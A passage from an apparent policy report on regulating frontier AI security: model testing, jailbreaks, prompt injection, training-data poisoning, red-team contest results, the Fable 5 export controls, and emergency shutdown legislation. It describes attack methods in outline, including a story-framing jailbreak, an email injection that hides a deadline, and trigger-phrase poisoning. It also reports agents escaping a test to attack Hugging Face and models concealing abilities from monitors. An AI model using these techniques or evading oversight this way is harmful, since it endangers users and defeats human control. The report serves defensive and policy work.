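The actual delay should be shorter, because companies already run their best models internally for weeks before release, and officials can test at the same time. In ARI's example, the examiners have followed the model for months, so the final test produces few surprises. A shortage of testers would cause more delay. A team that spends 45 days on each model can examine only eight a year, too few for the current pace of releases. Without more teams, officials would have to examine new abilities closely and approve minor updates with little review.

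Testing also puts both the developer's and the government's secrets at risk. If officials take a copy of the model to a government laboratory, they create another target for thieves. If they run the tests on the company's servers, the company may see classified questions. The team in ARI's example avoids much of this risk by working in an isolated area that the government controls. Confidential computing might protect the weights and the questions on the same machine once the hardware is reliable enough. Until then, testers should follow the same security rules as the developer's staff, and should not receive a copy of the weights when supervised access is enough.

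## Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection

Officials who test a model also need to know how easily someone can get around its safeguards. Adversarial robustness is how well a model and its safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. The main attacks are jailbreaks, prompt injection and training data poisoning.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. For example, a school might tell its tutoring chatbot not to give away homework answers, and a pupil might get them anyway by asking for a story in which a teacher reads them aloud. That trick works on one kind of request, whereas a universal jailbreak gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it is meant to refuse.

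In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant follows the instructions, and the user misses the deadline without knowing anything went wrong.

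In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants text where developers are likely to collect it for training, so that the finished model behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears in its input. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied this with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, using a phrase that made models produce gibberish. About 250 planted documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be very hard for a large model. The experiment did not show that anyone could plant subtle, dangerous behavior in a frontier model.

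### Why the attacks keep working

A language model receives everything as one stream of tokens, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page it has opened. Markers show where each part begins, but the model only learns a tendency to treat the parts differently. Database software once had a similar weakness, which let attackers run commands by typing them into a web form. Engineers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, because an assistant that summarises an email has to understand every sentence in it, including those that sound like instructions.

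Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, quotes researchers who call this problem "role confusion". They found that a change people would barely notice can alter which source a model attributes a text to. The researchers expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" until models can identify the source reliably.

Attackers also adapt to each new defence. When CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded far more often once the testers designed new ones for that model.

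More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) found that scores on ability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies, who leads a team of attackers at the British institute, credits engineering effort for the improvements in resistance.

### Layers of defence

Because any single defence can fail, developers combine several. The first is refusal training, in which the model learns to refuse from many examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals. An unusually worded request may not resemble any of these examples, so the model may still answer it.

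Classifiers are smaller AI models that check requests and answers separately from the main model. A disguised request may pass the request check but still produce an answthat the answer check flags. If refusal training misses 10% of attacks and a classifier independently misses 5%, only 0.5% get past both. The real figure is usually higher because a disguise that works against one layer often works against the other.

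To decide what to block in Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity tasks into four groups, from prohibited ones such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. It tries to block the two most dangerous groups. As a safety margin, it also blocks much of the third, which includes finding flaws that other models can already find. When a request is blocked, the user sees a notice and an older model answers instead.

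Such margins are expensive because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 10 million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones:

- dangerous requests blocked: 99
- harmless requests blocked: about 100,000

The classifier blocks about a thousand innocent requests for every dangerous one. Account checks can reduce these mistaken blocks by giving vetted users more freedom. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic promises similar access for biologists in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which gives staff time to investigate attacks but somewhat reduces customers' privacy.

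Limits on an agent's permissions are the best protection against prompt injection, because they still work after an attacker has fooled the model. An email assistant that cannot send messages cannot leak the inbox to a stranger, though it can still write a misleading summary. Such limits also make the assistant less useful, so companies are tempted to loosen them.

### What the tests have found

The newest figures come from Gray Swan, which ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In Gray Swan's separate tests on biological weapons, the success rate per attempt was 2.9% against GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon's.

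The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026 and released the results in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), investigators needed less than 12 hours with each chatbot to get an attack plan. Two helped plan a bombing, and two helped plan an attack on the electricity grid. GAO labelled the products A to D, so readers of its summary cannot tell which chatbot gave which answer.

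*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared four models under identical conditions in July. The team collected 67 publicly known or adapted techniques and combined them, either at random or with an expert's guidance. It counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

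| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The difference between the two pairs is too large to be chance, and the weaker pair failed against techniques that competitors already block. The zeros are less conclusive. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and if one in a thousand combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain no working ones about 37% of the time. The team also left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to a model's responses and are often the most powerful.

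UK AISI tests safeguards with attackers who adapt their methods. In February 2026 it announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times) reported that the institute's team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

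The most detailed evidence on prompt injection comes from a contest that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026. Gray Swan ran it with several developers, CAISI and the British institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 invented situations, such as sorting email or fixing code. An attempt succeeded if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly every situation, also hid it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

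These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve, because participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. But successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

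### Results from 2025 and what has changed

In early 2025 Anthropic published its study of "constitutional classifiers", which it trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computing use by about 24% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public trial later broke the system within days.

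Another public contest that year drew 1.8 million prompt injections against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. In October 2025 *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, examined 12 published defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A developer's claim to have blocked every attack on a fixed list is therefore weak evidence that its system would withstand attackers who adapt.

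Since then, the best-defended models have become much harder to attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. But protection is uneven. Davies reported that it took five hours to unlock biological misuse and only ten minutes to unlock other harmful content. This unevenness may help explain why GAO could still obtain a bombing plan in 2026, when developers had concentrated on biology and hacking.

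### From one attempt to many

Low success rates add up over repeated attempts, as they do in tests of a model's hacking skill. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. An attacker with many false accounts can start again, so checks on who opens accounts matter as much as the filters.

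Real attempts are not independent. Suppose one attacker in 100 knows a method that always works and the other 99 know nothing useful. The average success rate is again 1%, but 100 attempts by a randomly chosen attacker still have only a 1% chance of success. But attackers improve their odds by learning from failures, and one person who posts a working method online makes it available to everyone.

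Gray Swan's contest data suggest that skill matters a lot. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded, but only 1,179 participants succeeded even once. If each attempt had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, anyone who tried 100 times would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Some participants probably gave up after a few tries, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, a regulator would learn more from how long a skilled team needs to break a model than from the average success rate of thousands of amateurs.

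### The export controls on Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict two commercial models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
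| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government's order to suspend access followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

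Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

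Both powers fit the case badly. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Using a model also probably does not count as an export, since the user receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government will probably reply that users could copy a model through distillation, but the existing rules offer little support for that argument. The customer's lawsuit, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, raised the same question, but the court may never answer it because the department lifted the controls a week later.

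The public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research said it was not aimed at offensive use. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order reflected the government's own assessment of the risks. The government has not published that assessment, and Kessler said no review by other departments had taken place or was necessary.

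Anthropic trained a new classifier to get the controls lifted. It blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more ordinary programming work. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The company also agreed to work with officials on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity to them. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Kessler told other developers that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

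The episode showed that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge jailbreaks. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating them. It uses much the same criteria as the Frontier Model Forum's scale and also considers how easy the method is to discover. A jailbreak scores 0 if it gives the attacker nothing that existing tools don't. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score at or near 0. Officials would need to do their own scoring, because a developer has an interest in a low score.

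### What a law can require

A law that banned the release of any model open to jailbreaks would ban nearly every useful model. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible", and the British institute has found a way past every system it has tested. A developer also could not prove that it complied, because a failed attack shows only that one attacker did not succeed. The surest way to make a model resist more attacks is to have it refuse more requests, but a model that refused everything would be useless as well as secure.

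Congress can do more about how much effort developers make and what information they disclose. It could start by paying for research. A reliable way to separate instructions from data would help every company, so no single company has enough reason to fund the search. Contests to find attacks are also cheap. The one that Dziemian and colleagues analysed offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 in prize money per attack. CAISI and the British institute received the full data.

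Common test standards would make the results comparable. Nobody can currently say whether a 2.9% chance per attempt is better or worse than a cost of $278 per jailbreak. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* describes a bill to identify and reduce AI risks, improve coordination between government and industry, and promote secure and resilient AI, which are aims broad enough to include test standards. A good standard would define success, fix the attackers' time and budget, and require new attacks in each round. It should also count refusals of harmless requests, because developers could otherwise improve their scores with models that refuse too much to be useful.

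Researchers who look for flaws in good faith need legal protection. Developers' terms often forbid bypassing safeguards, so an outsider who reports a jailbreak may lose their account or face a lawsuit. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. That policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. It may not cover someone who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous chemistry advice, which is not a security flaw in the usual sense. Anthropic invites reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne, a site that connects companies with researchers, but a researcher who tests several companies' models needs protection from all of them.

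Congress could protect anyone who tests without harming other users, reports the flaw promptly to the developer or CAISI, and keeps dangerous details private. It should not protect anyone who runs a real attack or sells the method. In the June case, a single report led to the withdrawal of a product, which gives companies a new reason to discourage outside testing. A law should therefore also require officials to assess how serious a finding is before acting on it.

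Published results would help customers choose between models. The FRONTIER Act already requires a report on each new model, and Congress could add the model's score on a standard test, broken down by type of harm. The scores are of little use to attackers as long as the developer leaves out the attack methods. Publishing them would also put pressure on developers whose models are easy to break, which GAO's anonymous results cannot do.

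Without waiting for Congress, federal agencies can write purchasing contracts that require a minimum test score, separate permissions for each AI agent and timely repairs. Some legislators have proposed a cruder restriction on purchasing, the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar agencies from using Chinese open-weight models, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Requiring every model to pass the same tests would exclude insecure products wherever they came from.

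### The case for stricter duties

Some would go further and make a minimum level of protection compulsory. Careful companies cannot protect the public by themselves, because attackers can choose the weakest model. A terrorist whom Claude refuses can try Grok, for example. Timm and colleagues propose a "Minimal Standard" under which known or easily found combinations of common jailbreak techniques must not reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. At least two developers already appear to meet this standard using publicly described defences. This answers the objection that robustness is impossible, since other developers would only have to match them.

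Others want the government to check models before release. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, would give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models to evaluate their use in cyberattacks and weapons development.

Opponents reply that a test based on a fixed list of attacks soon becomes outdated, and that developers will train their models to pass it. Strict filters also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face's staff found in July. A minimum standard for American companies would leave foreign and open-weight models available. Davies found that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break.

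These objections are stronger against a rule that demands a particular result than against one that demands reasonable care. The Commerce Department could maintain the list of attacks, add to it every few months and give developers a deadline for blocking new ones. A developer would break the law if it left a known, serious jailbreak open, but not if someone invented a new one. To protect defenders, the rule could let companies offer vetted security staff a version with fewer filters, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Open-weight models would need a different approach, because a developer cannot add a filter to a copy already on someone else's computer.

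## Emergency plans and powers to halt a model

Some attacks will get past every safeguard. Preparedness is what governments and companies do in advance to limit the harm. It includes plans for responding to an AI emergency, defences that work whichever model causes the harm, and the legal power to halt a model.

### Detecting, deciding and warning

Loss of control is especially hard to plan for because it has few precedents. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), RAND's Somani and colleagues divide the response into detection, escalation and containment. They argue that developers and governments should agree in advance on the warning signs and on when to escalate.

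No such agreement existed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A government duty officer with a contact at each frontier developer could have asked all of them about the attack on the first day. The FRONTIER Act would supply the contacts by requiring each large developer to register three. But the bill does not require anyone to answer at night or at a weekend, which is when the July attack spread.

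Someone also needs the authority to lead the response. A 2016 presidential directive puts the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, in charge of investigating major cyberattacks and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims. An AI emergency could begin as a hack, a disease outbreak or a model that nobody can stop. A plan would have to name a lead agency for each case, and an official to make decisions while the cause is still unclear.

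China has done more of this on paper. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The committee asks companies to prepare before an emergency, monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically, act quickly, and review their own performance afterwards.

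The guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules so far mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to specific safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The policies cover only the first two phases, so China would still need better plans for response and recovery.

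Western developers' policies have much the same gap. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all commit to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards, but their policies say little about how a company would work with others if the safeguards failed. Mengesha attributes this to incentives, since a company that pays for spare capacity or slows its work bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit.

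Plans that are sensible on their own can also fail together. Suppose criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals. The developer plans to alert the government, the cloud company plans to wait for an order, and the health department expects the developer to warn the hospitals, so nobody warns them even though each organization follows its plan.

To expose such gaps, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry:

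1. An independent panel writes a set of emergency scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps and contradictions.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios.

Nobody has tried this for AI, and companies could file plans as vague as many of their safety frameworks. Mengesha suggests making companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger they had set themselves occurred. A voluntary trial with the few leading developers and cloud companies would be cheap and would show whether the plans contain enough detail to compare.

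### What exercises have tested

CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, held two tabletop exercises with AI companies in 2024, in which participants talked through an invented incident. The exercises led to a January 2025 playbook on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems. RAND has run games about uncontrolled AI, including "Robot Insurgency," a scenario described in 2025 in which participants played senior American officials facing a wave of cyberattacks by AI agents. Their response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. After the real attack in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to work out who was responsible.

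Discussions like these can reveal disagreements about who is in charge, but they do not test whether emergency measures work. In a more demanding exercise, organizers would call the emergency contacts on a Sunday, time how long a developer takes to shut down one model at every site, and have a hospital work for a day without its AI tools. Congress could require one such exercise a year, with a public summary of what went wrong. It could build on a 2022 law that requires the Department of Homeland Security to plan for catastrophic risks, including those from emerging technologies, and to test its strategy in an exercise.

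### Fixing software before attackers exploit it

When Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it gave defenders a chance to find software flaws before attackers had a comparable model. But someone still has to fix each flaw and install the fix on every machine. The WannaCry worm reached English hospitals about two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and many of the hospitals' computers still did not have the patch.

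AI can also help programmers rule out whole classes of flaw through formal verification. Someone uses precise logical language to state a property, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own area", and a person or an AI writes a proof that the code has it. A small checking program verifies every step of the proof. Users therefore have to trust only the checker and the statement of the property, not the AI that wrote the proof.

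Formal verification used to be extremely slow. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Anthropic described the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. The comparison with seL4 is inexact because many of the new proofs cover narrower properties. One proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it does not rule out a stolen password or a mistake in the program's design.

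What this work mainly needs from a legislature is money. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that banks and power companies use, and large numbers of AI-generated bug reports add to their work. Congress could pay for maintainers and for proofs of the most widely used libraries. It could also set deadlines for operators of critical systems to install urgent patches, with exceptions for equipment that they cannot safely restart.

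### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a model still needs the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is. These checks work equally well whether the customer got help from a commercial chatbot, a stolen model or a textbook.

Screening of DNA orders has not been reliable. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. AI also creates new ways to evade screening. For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins so that their sequences looked different but the toxins would probably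 still work. Screening software missed many of them. After an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make the toxins, so some of the designs that got through might have been harmless.

American policy has relied on conditions attached to federal funding. A 2024 framework required researchers with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and an executive order in May 2025 called for revising it. A terrorist could buy DNA without a federal grant, so Congress would have to cover every supplier, as well as the manufacturers of benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. The law should require regular test orders like those of Edison and colleagues, because a supplier can have good screening software and still ignore its warnings. It should also let suppliers tell one another about suspicious customers,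 because someone turned away by one company can otherwise try another.

### Protecting critical infrastructure

Power companies, water utilities and hospitals can limit the damage from an attack by separating their control systems from the internet, keeping backups offline and practising manual operation. These measures predate AI, but capable agents let attackers attack many small utilities at once, including those that were previously not worth a skilled hacker's time.

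In August the Governor of California (2026) announced a programme to strengthen the cyber defences of state agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure, with an AI cybersecurity officer in every state agency. Other states could copy this without regulating developers.

Small utilities need money more than advice, and regulators need clear authority. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to use an existing law to add cybersecurity to states' inspections of water systems, but withdrew the requirement that year after states and water associations sued. Only Congress can settle that dispute. Operators also need legal protection when they share details of attacks. The June draft of the federal AI bill would have renewed the expiring Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

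### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

Better defences take years to build, and some emergencies will call for stopping a model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the sponsors' summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, "imminent" means present or impending.

The process may start with a referral from an independent verification organisation (IVO), which has 72 hours to report such a risk. The Secretary can also act without a referral, including against smaller frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets the following timetable, counted from the day the developer receives the order.

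| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

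The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The developer normally gets advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

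An order can stop short of a complete shutdown. It could bar one group of users, forbid one use, or apply only until the developer adds a particular safeguard. It can also cover training and internal use, so it could stop a model that has not been released to customers.

A delay by the Secretary could accidentally allow a dangerous model back into service. If the developer requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue the final order, which cannot be issued before that decision. If the decision is more than five days late, the provisional order lapses, and the bill forbids a second one based on the same facts. Congress could prevent this by extending the provisional order for a few days when a decision is late.

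A developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final order follows, except on constitutional grounds. It can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because a different decision would have been better.

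The fine for defying an order is up to $10 million a day, which the biggest developers could afford. A company with annual sales of $30 billion takes in about $82 million a day, so the maximum fine would take only about 12% of that. The criminal penalty is a stronger deterrent, because anyone who wilfully defies an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

### The kill switch bill

The FRONTIER Act gives officials the power to order a shutdown, but section 8 does not require companies to make sure beforehand that they can carry one out. A rival bill would require this. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on the same day, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

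The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users or shut it down entirely. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA, could order them to do so after a "covered incident".

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
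| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk, even if nothing has happened yet | An incident that has already occurred |
| Minimum harm | About 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | 10 deaths or $100 million of damage, but none for loss of control or hiding from monitors |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Internal appeal | Decision within 30 days | Decision within five days; no answer means refusal |
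| Checks on compliance | None specified | Audit, remote data or inspection |
| Maximum daily fine | $10 million | $20 million |

After an order, the company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating data for investigators, and warn users where practicable.

The kill switch bill covers systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. At an assumed $3 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, running at 40% of its peak speed, that buys:

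($100 million ÷ $3) × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about half the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and it will rise as computing gets cheaper. But the bill covers a company only if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would not cover a laboratory that kept a dangerous model entirely to itself. The listed powers also don't mention training.

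The two bills would work better together. The kill switch bill has the better rules for preparing and checking a shutdown, while the FRONTIER Act includes a power to stop training and sets time limits. But Congress could not pass both as written and have them work together, because the FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only federal power to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly refers to that section, and the kill switch bill does not.

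### The SAFE AI Act and California

The outline of the SAFE AI Act, a third House proposal, includes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. In November the sponsors were still asking for comments on the text, so the most important details, the time limits and appeals, are not yet settled.

California might act first. In September Governor Gavin Newsom revived the idea of a kill switch, which had been part of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. An expert group then advised state agencies on recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November. The summary in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes these proposals:

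- The state would set basic safety standards, and outsiders would test models during training, development and use.
- Companies would need a shutdown procedure that someone has verified, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This gives officials a narrower role than either federal bill does, which suits a state with fewer technical staff. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

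The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would probably block California's compulsory outside testing but not its shutdown power. The clause does not mention emergency orders, and section 8 restricts only how federal officials can order a shutdown. A developer could therefore face separate federal and California shutdown orders, with different conditions for lifting them.

### Vague triggers

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows in advance what an "imminent catastrophic risk" looks like in a model. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for the assessment, and it does not require the Secretary to publish any. A Secretary who wanted more discretion could avoid the assessment by not publishing methods. Congress should set a deadline for publishing them.

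The law on electricity emergencies is more specific. The Energy Secretary can order emergency measures after the president declares a "grid security emergency", which must involve a physical attack, a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse or a geomagnetic storm (Federal Register, 2018). An AI law could similarly list events that staff can observe, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server or continuing to run after an order to stop.

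The July attack would have been a difficult case under both bills. An escape that harms nobody must be reported under the FRONTIER Act, but the emergency power applies only to catastrophic risk, as the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, and the agents had come nowhere near causing harm on that scale. The kill switch bill has a lower threshold but excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment. Congress should state in the bill that the exclusion ends there, because a law written after this attack should cover it.

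A threshold can also be too low. Under the kill switch bill, a covered incident occurs when a model hides an ability from a monitoring system, even if no harm follows. Because models already hold back on some tasks without disclosing it, Homeland Security might often have grounds to act. The bill requires a proportionate response, which should rule out shutting down a popular product over a single low-effort answer, but a company would have to obey the order while it appealed.

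### Political misuse

A president could use an emergency power to punish a company that criticised the government or to help a competitor. Section 8 leaves room for this because the Secretary issues the order, may choose the officer who hears the appeal, and does not have to publish a provisional order. A company could lose its main product for 45 days before a court considered whether the evidence justified the order. A private threat to issue an order might be enough to win concessions.

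However, officials can already do much of this with fewer restraints. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the current arrangement a de facto licensing system. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Section 8 would give a company written reasons, a hearing, a time limit and eventually review by a judge, which is more protection than the export control letter gave Anthropic in June.

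Those protections apply only when officials restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could give a different reason, such as the risk of a foreign military using the model, and rely on export controls again. The company would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. Congress could close this gap by applying the same procedure to any federal order that takes a frontier model away from the public.

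Two further changes would reduce the risk of abuse. A judge could review a provisional order within about ten days, in private if the evidence is secret, while the order stays in force. Congress could also limit renewals, which the bill allows indefinitely. Emergency orders tend to be prolonged. In the longest case described in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, the Energy Department repeatedly renewed an order that kept two coal-fired units in Virginia running. A congressional override would be hard to use, because under a 1983 Supreme Court decision Congress needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, to cancel an executive action. An order that expires after 180 days unless Congress votes to extend it would avoid that problem.

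### Users who depend on the model

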